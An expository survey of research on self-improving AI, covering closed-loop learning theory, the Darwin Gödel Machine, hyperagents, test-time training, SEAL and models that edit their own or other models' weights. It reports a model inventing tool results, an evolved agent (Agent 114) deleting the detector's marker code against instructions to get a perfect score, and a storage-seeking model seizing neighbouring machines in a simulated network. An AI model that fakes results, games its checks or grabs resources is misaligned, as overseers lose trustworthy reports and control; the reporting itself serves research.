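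He also appeals to a standard result in information theory, that processing data cannot add information about whatever produced them. That is true, but a system can leave much of the information it has unused. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaGo needed an enormous amount of computation to play well.

In a later version of the paper, Zenil withdraws two earlier claims as too strong and describes his thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. He now accepts that a shrinking share of outside data can be enough if its cumulative effect has no limit. For example, a share that falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approaches zero, but its sum grows without limit, so any error the model started with eventually fades. The new errors in each round would have to shrink too. He also accepts that a system which generates its own training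 data and checks that data against independent evidence is doing more than imitating a distribution. This description fits most of the systems people mean by self-improving AI.

### What a closed system would need

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about systems with no outside input at all. He imagines an agent inside a closed system and an observer outside who judges its performance but cannot influence it. The agent can master any ability the observer cares about, he argues, on three conditions:

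- **Feedback.** The system must produce informative feedback that stays in line with the observer's judgement.
- **Coverage.** The agent must keep generating sufficiently varied experience, including experience of the kind the observer will test.
- **Scale.** It must have enough memory and computing power.

He treats scale as a temporary difficulty if computing power keeps growing. Coverage is harder, because an agent that chooses its own experience can narrow the range of that experience without warning. Feedback is hardest, because the observer's judgement never enters the system, so the agent has to learn from a substitute score. Reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that scores poorly, but not errors in how the score is defined.

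Schaul thinks none of the usual training signals for language models meets the first condition. The loss for predicting the next token comes from real text, but it is a poor guide to usefulness and does not extend beyond that text. Human preferences are a good guide, but the system is no longer closed if it has to ask people for them. A reward model trained on those preferences keeps the system closed, but the agent can exploit it.

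His example of a system that could work is an agent that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A proof checker rewards it for each new theorem it proves from a collection. The agent also invents lemmas and stores them for use in longer proofs. It might prove the hypothesis without any outside input after the start.

This seems to contradict Zenil, mainly because the two draw the system's boundary in different places. Schaul puts the proof checker inside the closed system, while Zenil would count its verdicts as an external signal. Both think an agent needs a source of correction that it cannot manipulate.

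For subjects without a proof checker, Schaul proposes that the agent play many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for everything at once. A "meta-critic" then decides which games are worth playing, and it can wait to see how a game changed the agent before deciding. Schaul's paper is a position paper with no experiments, and nobody has shown that a meta-critic would stay reliable for thousands of rounds.

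### Survival in place of a judge

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, tried to remove the judge. They put a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, in a simulated network of computers with files, passwords and faults. The model explored the network, wrote code to free up storage space and ran it. If an attempt increased the model's available space, the record of that attempt went into its training data. Space stands for survival because an agent with more storage can keep more copies of itself.

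After collecting 4,500 records, the researchers trained a new version on them, along with 500 ordinary programming questions to limit forgetting. They then put the new version in the network to collect more records. In one line of descent, each version learned from all the earlier records. In separate tests, the original model took over an average of 5.2 GB per run, the second version 18.1 GB and the thirteenth 25.6 GB. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from the first round of training, and versions three to nine all averaged about 20 or 21 GB. The researchers also observed the model making deliberate mistakes to get informative error messages, though nobody had told it to.

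Storage space is a fixed measure in Dodgson and colleagues' system, where the model is prompted to find and free more of it. Yet they say that the system has no objective function and that gaming a proxy is impossible in it. The operating system counts the free space, so the model can't gain anything with persuasive nonsense, as it might with a learned judge. But only space is measured, so the model does gain by taking over neighbouring machines, and the researchers wanted to see how long it would take to unlearn its trained refusal to write potentially destructive code. Survival wasn't really at stake either, because the system generated a new network when the model had broken one too badly to use.

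### Revising the evaluator along with the model

Several systems from 2026 try to keep the evaluator from falling behind by improving it too. Chen and colleagues count at least five independent versions of the idea:

- The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a population of agents together with the evaluators that judge them.
- JudgeFit finds out what each automated judge can tell apart before trusting its scores.
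- BinEval breaks a judge's overall verdict into yes-or-no questions, which are easier to check.
- Self-Trained Verification makes the checker the main thing that training improves.
- CoSPlay, a system for writing code, evolves programs and tests together.

CoSPlay addresses the case in which one model writes both the program and its tests. A model that misunderstands leap years may write a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year, and its faulty function will pass. If there are many programs and tests, some will disagree, and the disagreements show where to look for mistakes. But if most of the tests contain the same mistake, comparing them with the programs may remove the correct tests.

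Revising an evaluator requires a standard for judging whether the new one is better than the old one. If that standard is agreement with the model, the evaluator and the model can become more consistent with each other while both are wrong. If it is a separate score for evaluators, the selection problem recurs, because the best-scoring of 100 evaluators will also have scored well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues leave open whether revising the evaluator solves this problem or only moves it to another level.

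A revised measure still has to be checked, but checking it can take far fewer labels than training a model. Suppose people label 200 answers as right or wrong. That is far too few for training, but usually enough to estimate a judge's accuracy to within about six percentage points, if the judge is right about 80% of the time. The judge can then score a million answers. As the model changes, it will produce new kinds of answers, perhaps including persuasive mistakes that the first 200 did not contain, so people or experiments have to supply fresh labels from time to time. Nobody has established how little of this outside evidence is enough.

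A-Evolve-Training used its leaderboard in much the same way. A few outside scores per round were enough to expose a development metric that the agents could otherwise have pursued indefinitely. Those scores could not be used to judge whether the logic puzzles were worth getting better at, and the constitution gave the meta agent no way to question the leaderboard itself. Chen and colleagues use the term "frame lock-in" for the general problem, in which a loop keeps working on a question that no longer matters, even though the loop may be honest, varied and stable.

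## Self-improvement with frozen weights

A system that works towards a fixed measure can at least change, whereas a frozen model cannot, which makes frozen weights look like the more basic obstacle to a seed AI. The reasoning behind premises 2 and 4 of the incompatibility argument is mostly about retention:

1. A system improves itself only if it keeps what it gains, so that later attempts start from a better position.
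2. A deployed model keeps nothing in its weights.
3. Therefore a deployed model cannot improve itself.

Step 1 is one of the four conditions for recursion, and step 2 is what freezing means. But the conclusion also requires the assumption that the system can keep gains only in its weights.

### A processor that never changes

A processor's circuits, and the instructions it can carry out, normally stay the same for as long as it works, but the program stored in the computer's memory can be replaced with a more efficient one. A program that sorts a million records by comparing every record with every other needs about 500 billion comparisons. On the same processor, a program that merges short sorted lists into longer ones needs about 20 million, which is 25,000 times fewer.

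A person made that improvement. But the memory could also hold a program that writes and tests other programs. If that program writes, stores and starts a better version of itself, the computer has changed its improvement procedure, kept the change and begun to use it, without altering its transistors. None of this could happen if the memory were read-only. So the retention argument is right that gains need somewhere to accumulate, but wrong that this must be the part that does the computing.

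In an agent, the frozen model corresponds to the processor and the harness to the programs in memory. Zhou and colleagues write the whole system at round *t* as

Aₜ = (Mₜ, Hₜ),

where M is the model with its weights and H is the harness, made up of tools, context, memory, skills and code. A skill here is a stored package of instructions for one kind of task. Freezing the weights holds M constant and leaves H free to change. In fact, changes to the harness can be the most durable ones an agent makes during use. Chen and colleagues point out that a revised answer disappears when the episode ends and that weight updates made during use last for a session, while changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely.

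### What the frozen model still has to do

Unlike a processor, which carries out any valid program exactly as written, a language model sometimes misreads its instructions or skips a step. A better procedure is therefore of little use if the model cannot complete it correctly. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 50-step procedure without error about 61% of the time and a 200-step procedure about 13% of the time.

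The harness can help by turning steps into code, which the processor executes reliably. The model still has to write the code, decide when to run it and interpret the output. Some instructions are also hard to turn into code. For example, a note telling an agent to check whether a proof is circular will only help if the model can recognise a circular proof.

This limit is less strict in principle than in practice. An agent that can write any program could write one that trains a better model, and the system would then no longer depend on its original weights. While it still depends on them, changes to the harness can improve the system only up to what the model can do with help, and that has to be found by experiment.

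### Early agents that rewrite themselves

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early form of the idea. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe it as a meta-agent that generates agents for other tasks. The system updates the meta-agent according to its "meta-utility", a score based on how good the generated solutions are. For example, if one meta-agent turns out programs that score 60 on average, and a revised version turns out programs that score 66, the revised version has the higher meta-utility and takes over. (The numbers are invented.)

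The language model, the tasks and the scoring method stay fixed, but the meta-agent changes. The system keeps the new meta-agent and uses it for the next round, so it meets the first three conditions for recursion. Whether it meets the fourth depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues object that in this system and some others, the tasks or the meta-utility do not always require the skills needed for self-improvement. Still, meta-utility has an advantage over an ordinary benchmark score because it rates an improver by what it produces.

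Later agents differ mainly in when they make their changes. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which modifies itself by "monkey patching", or replacing parts of a program while it runs. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while repairing software. Live-SWE-Agent shows that an agent with frozen weights can still change after its developers release it.

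### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It begins with one coding agent, a small Python program around a frozen model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. Jenny Zhang and her colleagues kept the agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see.

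The system stores its agents in an archive, which at first contains only this one. In each round it selects a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it has, so an agent that solves 40% of its tasks and has no children may well have a better chance than one that solves 50% and has four. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being selected.

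The next step is diagnosis, which uses a prompt written by people. The prompt contains the parent's code, the log of its attempt at a task, the solution it submitted and the official tests. It also includes instructions to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out this request on its own code to produce the child.

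The child first attempts ten benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks among the two best in the archive attempts more tasks, for a total of 200.

A child agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This rule serves the same purpose as novelty search in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, since a change that lowers the score now may lead to something better later. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

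SWE-bench consists of reported bugs in real Python projects, and Zhang and colleagues used a subset that people had judged solvable. The other benchmark, Polyglot, has smaller tasks in several programming languages. The results after 80 rounds were as follows.

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench (subset of tasks) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (50 tasks used in the search) | 14.0% | 38.0% |
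| Polyglot (full benchmark) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The best agent scored lower on the full Polyglot benchmark than on the 50 tasks that helped to select it, as one would expect after picking the best of many candidates. About a third of its apparent gain on Polyglot did not carry over to the full benchmark. The SWE-bench agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but fell short of the best closed-source agents. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

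The changes were the sort a competent programmer might make. Later agents could view part of a file and replace a specific piece of text, whereas the first agent had to rewrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them.

An agent tuned to one benchmark might have learned only that benchmark's quirks, especially since the diagnosis step had access to the official tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested each winner on the other benchmark. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved there. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. So a good deal of the improvement was general, though it transferred less well from Polyglot to SWE-bench.

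### Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine improves at improving

Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, bear on this question. In one, the first agent did all the editing, so better agents joined the archive but never made any changes themselves. Scores rose early on, then levelled off below those of the full system. If the improved agents had been no better at editing than the original, letting them edit should have made no difference. The full system's higher scores are therefore some evidence of recursion.

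In the other ablation, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each change built on the most recent agent that could still edit code. This version made very little progress on SWE-bench, because a bad edit could leave the agent worse at making the next one. A system can thus end up worse off by using its changed improvement procedure, and the archive lets it return to an earlier agent.

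Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing itself, since self-editing is a coding task. That is plausible, but the two skills are not identical. In the Polyglot runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the self-editing while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the benchmark tasks, so a change that helped o3-mini would not necessarily make Claude a better editor.

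The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly keeps its changes and uses them in later rounds, and its benchmark scores rise overall. It meets the first condition only in part, because an agent can rewrite the code it uses to make edits but not the diagnosis prompt, the rule for choosing parents or the rules of the archive. People also chose the model and the benchmarks, which stay fixed.

### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

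Zhang and colleagues also used the system to work on a fault in its own agents. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote what looked like a command and its result without running anything. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the harness insert markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it must have been imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point per task for avoiding such imitations, and up to two if it also used tools in every call to the model. The researchers scored each agent on three tasks and ran the search for 150 rounds.

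Agent 96 reached 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector found no imitations because the model had no markers to imitate, but the model could still invent results.

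The researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification. This kind of gaming happened more often when they left the code visible, but hiding it wasn't enough because the agents still controlled the records it relied on. An evaluator for a self-editing agent needs evidence that the agent cannot edit, such as a log kept by the computer outside the agent's program.

### Hyperagents

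The assumption that better task performance means better self-editing breaks down outside programming. An agent that gets better at writing poems, for instance, doesn't thereby get better at editing code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, responded by making the improvement procedure itself editable. (Jenny Zhang is the first author of both papers.)

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The **task agent** does the task, and the **meta agent** modifies the program, including the meta agent itself. The first meta agent had almost no built-in method. Its prompt was an instruction to modify any part of the code in a given folder, and it could look up earlier results and see how many rounds remained. The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive but drops its human-written diagnosis prompt.

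On coding, the gains were similar to those of the earlier system. The researchers also tried two very different tasks together: predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the held-out test. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds each.

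| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent, before any search | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored zero on paper decisions, where even guessing should get about half right, because it did not give its answers in the required format. Part of the rise to 0.71 therefore comes from learning how to submit an answer. The systems that stayed at zero mostly never learned this, which makes the difference in judgement between them and the full system look larger than it is. The full system's lead over the version that people had adapted was not statistically significant for either task.

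The robot results don't depend on a format in the same way. Rewarding height directly teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. To score higher it must jump, but it has to crouch first, which lowers the height reward, so training gets stuck at standing. The hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made it jump.

#### Measuring the meta agent separately

A rising task score does not show that the meta agent has improved, because even a poor improver can make progress if it has enough attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much a given meta agent achieves in a fixed number of attempts, *k*:

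imp@*k* = test score of the best task agent it produces in *k* attempts − test score of the task agent it started with.

The meta agent stays fixed, so the measure reflects how well it improves other agents, not how well it improves itself. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards and gave them the new task of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They also separated the two parts to find out which one produced the benefit. The table shows imp@50 for five runs.

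| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, even though it had never worked on the subject. Meta agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in a similar test. This test provides stronger evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations that the improvement procedure itself improved, because it tests the meta agent on its own.

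The evolved code suggests that it worked because the meta agents kept records, which let a frozen model build on experiments it could not otherwise remember. Without being told to, they wrote programs to track scores across generations and took notes on what they had tried. In one note, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, and that generation 64 was better balanced. A meta agent later noted that generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and that accuracy had fallen to 52%, attributed this to an overcorrection, and set stricter criteria for the next attempt.

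The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The first grader also scored zero because of its answer format, so a meta agent that fixed the format quickly would get a large imp@50 even if it made little progress after that. In longer runs of 200 rounds, where the meta agents could keep changing, those that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting from evolved hyperagents seems to have sped up early progress, but there is no clear evidence yet that it raises the score that can eventually be reached.

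A further experiment avoided the format problem by starting with a working, human-designed grader. After 200 rounds with an evolved meta agent, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The improvement was real but modest, and came mostly from recognising solutions that were partly or almost correct.

#### What stayed fixed

Hyperagents meet the first condition more fully than the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and they keep and use their changes in the same way. They also gain overall, at least on these tasks. But people still fixed the model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of rounds. In the main experiments they fixed the choice of parents too, which gives each agent the weight

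w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores and n is the number of working children. Take an archive of three agents. One scores 0.5 and has no children, one scores 0.6 and has three, and one scores 0.2 and has none, so m is about 0.43. Their chances of selection are about 69%, 22% and 9%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers also let the agents rewrite this rule, starting from random selection. In every run, the agents came up with versions of a well-known method that gives extra weight to options with few trials so far. Average performance across the two tasks was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random selection and 0.53 for the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment shows that agents can rewrite this part of the search but not that they can do it better than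 people.

Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may be the reason, and they do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. They measured progress by round, but an evolved agent may call the model more often in each round than its ancestors did, so some of the gain could come from extra computation.

Both systems also improved themselves before deployment. Zhou and colleagues classify the Darwin Gödel Machine as offline for this reason, and contrast it with agents that update their memory as they work. One example is ReasoningBank, which extracts strategies from an agent's successes and failures for use in later tasks. The offline systems show that an agent with frozen weights can improve itself, but only the online ones show that it can learn while in use.

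### How much comes from the harness and how much from the model

Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the first and the best SWE-bench agents with other models, without evolving either agent further. The search had used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model in the agent | First harness | Evolved harness | Gain from the harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
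| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 points |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 points |

Replacing the old Claude model with the newer one and the first harness with the evolved one raises the score by 39.5 points. Changing the harness first adds 30 points, and the newer model then adds 9.5. Changing the model first lowers the score by one point, which is well within chance, and the evolved harness then adds 40.5. In either order, the harness accounts for at least three-quarters of the gain in this comparison.

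However, the comparison favours the harness. The first harness was deliberately bare, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the two Claude models are successive versions. A bigger step between models, or a better initial harness, could easily reverse the proportions. The two kinds of gain also depend on each other. The newer Claude did no better than the old one in the first harness, but did better in the evolved one. The evolved harness improved o3-mini's results only a third as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

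That last result fits the limit on frozen models, since a harness can only help a model that can use what it offers. It may also have occurred because the search had fitted the harness to Claude. Zhang and colleagues think the underlying model limits their system, and suggest letting the system rewrite its own training script to update the model as well. They did not try this because training such models takes a lot of computing power and would have made the experiment much more complicated.

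## Models that change their own weights in use

Cost deterred Zhang and colleagues from updating the model in their agents, and it is one of several reasons developers stop a model's learning before they release it. Some of the other reasons come from how neural networks learn, and some reflect choices that developers could make differently.

### Why developers stop the learning

A network uses the same weights for many things, so a change that teaches it something new can damage something old. A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show how this catastrophic forgetting happens. Its output is

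output = a × (first input) + b × (second input).

Suppose both weights, a and b, are 2, and the network correctly answers 4 when both inputs are 1. It now has to learn to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on the new example raises a to 3 and leaves b at 2, because b has no effect on that answer. The network now gets the new example right but answers 5 to the old one. Setting a to 3 and b to 1 would give the right answer to both, but training on the new example alone doesn't lower b.

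The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones. Dodgson and colleagues did this when they added ordinary programming questions to the records of their storage-seeking model. For a large model, developers would have to keep suitable old data and pay to train on it again. They also can't be sure which abilities an update will damage. Forgetting therefore makes learning in use expensive and unreliable, but still possible.

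A network can also lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. Networks trained in the standard way gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. One likely cause is that some units end up producing 0 for every input, and training then has no effect on them. The researchers kept their networks learning by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. These networks were far smaller than a language model, so it is unclear how soon a large model would run into the problem.

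Providers give every user the same weights mostly for economic reasons, whereas forgetting and loss of plasticity are technical problems. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes, so separate copies for a million users would need 54 million gigabytes. An **adapter** is much smaller because it keeps a large matrix of weights fixed and stores only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, thin matrices of 5,000 by 16 and 16 by 5,000 hold 160,000 numbers in total, compared with 25 million in the original. A provider could probably afford to store one adapter per user, though running many different adapters at once is more complicated than running one model.

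Alternatively, all users could share one model that learns from everybody. Many recommendation systems already work roughly like this, since they keep training on what people click. With a chatbot, one user's false claims or private details could end up in the answers another user gets.

Of the reasons developers keep a model's weights fixed after release, safety testing is most clearly a choice. Developers could release a neural network that goes on learning, but safety tests done before release would then reveal less about the model people were using.

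### Learning for a single question

**Test-time training** avoids most of these problems by making the learning temporary. Chen and colleagues define it as updating a model's weights during deployment, in response to the current question or session, without a separate training phase on prepared data.

Suppose a user gives a model three worked examples of a grid puzzle and asks it to solve a fourth. Each example has up to eight orientations, counting mirror images, so the system can turn the three examples into as many as 24. It takes a few gradient steps on these, perhaps in an adapter, answers the fourth puzzle with the changed weights, and then discards the changes. In-context learning would use the same three examples, but only as text in the prompt.

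The next user gets the original, tested weights, so the model has not forgotten anything it knew before. What it learned from each puzzle is lost, and it starts its thousandth from the same weights as its first. Test-time training shows that a model can learn in the strict sense while it works, which contradicts premise 4 as a claim about what is possible. But it doesn't meet the second condition for recursion, that the system keeps its changes.

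### SEAL

Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models) in 2025. It lets the model decide how to turn the examples into training data, a choice people make in ordinary test-time training. *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes SEAL's two loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a **self-edit** containing new training data and sometimes training settings, such as step size. For a passage about a historic city, the self-edit might be a list of statements about the city's age, location and culture. The system trains an adapter on these statements, then tests the model on the passage without showing it the text.

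The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several for the same passage, and the system tries each one separately, keeps those that lead to better answers, and trains the model to write more like them.

The researchers tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. It answered about 33% of the questions correctly before any adaptation, and training it directly on the passages barely helped. SEAL raised the score to 47%, according to Inc. Russia. On tasks with only a few examples, SEAL reached 72.5%, almost four times the baseline. *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial que puede escribir su propio* (El Español, 2025) reported that this was better than both in-context learning and self-edits from a model that had not been through the outer loop, so the model did learn to write more useful self-edits.

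That meets part of the first condition, since writing self-edits is part of the improvement procedure. But people wrote the outer loop, and it stays the same. The loop also needs questions with known answers, which new documents usually lack. After the loop has finished, the model can still write notes on a new document and train on them, but nothing checks whether the notes are right.

SEAL also suffers from catastrophic forgetting. El Español noted that the model's performance on earlier tasks fell considerably as it made successive self-edits. Each self-edit also takes tens of seconds of computing, so trying 1,000 at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours.

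### A large model edits a small one

Test-time training and SEAL both use gradient descent. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post about a different method, in which one language model reads another's weights and writes new values for some of them. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 873 million weights. When the small model reasons at length before answering, it tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens.

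Astra used Python to examine the weights and tried the small model on practice problems, but it did not use gradients. It traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 weights there, about 0.015% of the total. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the published weights with the originals and found that the edit has the form

W ← W − α uuᵀW,

where W holds the weights through which part of a layer writes its output, u is a direction in that output, and α sets the strength of the edit. The term uuᵀW is the part of the output that points along u. With α = 1, the edit removes that part, and with α = 0.05 it weakens it by 5%. Astra used α = 6, so an output of 2 along u becomes 2 − 12 = −10. The edit reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong.

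The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 93% to about 33%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, according to Inc. Russia.

Most of this seems to be ability the model already had. Syed found that, with long reasoning switched off, the original model solved 41.0% of the MATH-500 problems. The MIT researchers also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops, and found no significant improvement in its mathematics.

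Syed also tested what a frontier model adds to ordinary training. He selected the weights with the largest gradients and trained only those, using the small model's own correct answers to practice problems. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, training 140 weights raised the score from 15.4% to 39.0%. Training runs took two to nine minutes, whereas Astra's successful session took about 20 hours. In another test, training about 140,000 weights at random positions worked nearly as well as training carefully chosen ones, so changing 0.015% of the weights is less precise than it sounds.

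Astra's edit did have an advantage when the model was allowed long answers. The table gives Syed's results with a limit of 32,768 tokens, counting only finished, correct answers.

| Edit | MATH-500 score | Average tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra's edit | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Gradient training of 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Astra's edit plus gradient training of 139,750 weights, at half strength | 62.2% | 11,523 |

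The trained edits made the model stop sooner, and part of their effect was much like adding the same push at every word. Astra's edit depended on the text and let the model reason longer. Each fixed something the other did not, so combining them worked best.

Editing can also teach a small model which task to do. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested this on six simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or the past tense of a verb. Without examples, the unedited model scored almost nothing, because the prompt didn't indicate the task. With 16 examples in the prompt, it averaged 89.3%. Astra's edits encoded the task in the weights and raised the average to 92.6% with no examples, while two versions of ordinary training averaged 86.5% and 88.2%. The lead over training came mainly from one task, adding 7 to a number, and the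 methods scored about the same on the other five.

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, told Hindustan Times, in *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, that Astra could probably edit another model's weights only because it had been trained on earlier experiments in which people did so. The models it edited were also thousands of times smaller than Astra. Astra improved another model this way, but its own weights stayed the same, so it did not improve itself.

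### A model edits itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model do this to itself. They used Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, which anyone can download, and gave it sessions of a few hours. A session goes as follows:

1. The model answers 256 practice problems in mathematics. The researchers' program grades them against reference answers and tells the model how many were right and how many ran out of tokens.
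2. The model then works in turns. In each turn it can write Python code that reads or replaces its weights, or it can ask for a test run. A test run either answers practice problems or returns the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next.
3. After at most 20 test runs and 200 pieces of code, the model submits an edit or withdraws it.

The program blocks gradients, training software, internet access and some edits, such as multiplying a whole matrix by one number. The edits change only the copy of the model under test, while the copy that does the reasoning keeps its original weights. The self-reference theorem is not an obstacle here, because the model can open its weights as files.

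#### How it finds and tests an edit

In one session, answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, and 80.5% of them reached the limit before finishing. Nearly all the finished answers were correct, so the model looked for what kept it from finishing. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and tried weakening the difference between them in its late layers, but this mostly made performance worse. It then averaged its layer 8 hidden states for 20 finished answers and for 20 unfinished ones, and took the direction from the finished average to the unfinished one as u. Its final edit was the formula above with α = 0.05.

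To judge an edit, the model runs a **paired test**. The original and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds, which reduces differences due to chance. For each problem *i*, let dᵢ be the share of answers that the edited weights get right minus the share that the original weights get right. Over *m* problems, the estimated gain and its standard error are

gain = (1/m) Σ dᵢ

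standard error = √( Σ(dᵢ − gain)² / (m(m − 1)) ).

As an invented example, suppose a model answers each of four problems twice with its original weights and twice with its edited weights. The original weights get 1, 0, 2 and 1 answers right, and the edited weights get 2, 1, 2 and 1. The share of correct answers rises by 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 on the four problems, so the average gain is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14. That gain could easily be luck, and a careful editor would test more problems before keeping the edit.

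The edit to layer 8 did better in all three of its paired tests. On 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens, it raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain.

#### Eight sessions

Fan and colleagues then changed the procedure to let the model compare up to four edits in one test run. Before it decided whether to submit an edit, the program also tested the edit once on 256 reserved problems that the model could not read. The first eight sessions went as follows, with accuracy measured on the same 490 held-out problems.

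| Session | Edit | Decision | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | – | – | 57.2% |
| 1 | Raised a setting called the time-step bias in 7 layers | Submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtracted one direction from layer 63, at α = 5 | Submitted | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None survived the model's own tests | Withdrawn | – |
| 5 and 6 | Changed the decay rate in one layer or in nine | Withdrawn after the reserved test | – |
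| 8 | Raised the time-step bias slightly in 48 layers | Submitted | 63.8% |

The gain in session 1 could be due to chance, but those in sessions 2 and 8 almost certainly are not. The best edit, which was also the simplest, added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every layer of one type. According to the model's explanation, this made those layers forget earlier text faster, so long reasoning got stuck less often.

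As with Astra's edit, the improvement came from finishing more answers. The share that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1% in session 8. About 86% of finished answers were correct both before and after the edit. The additional finished answers may have been to harder problems, in which case maintaining that accuracy would be a small achievement, but there is no sign that the model learned any mathematics.

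The five withdrawals are somewhat encouraging. In sessions 5 and 6, the gain on the reserved test was only 0.2 points, well within chance, and the model withdrew edits it would otherwise have kept.

#### Why the gains do not accumulate

Fan and colleagues write that over these eight sessions, the accuracy of the model in use "only rises". The results did come in rising order, but three unrelated results would do so one time in six by chance. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the total gain after eight sessions is the 6.6 points from session 8 alone.

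The experiment also leaves the third condition for recursion untested. The edited model never ran a session, so nobody knows whether it would be better or worse than the original at finding edits. A model that finishes more maths problems might also finish more of its analysis, or the edit might have harmed another skill the work requires. Fan and colleagues suggest testing this in future work.

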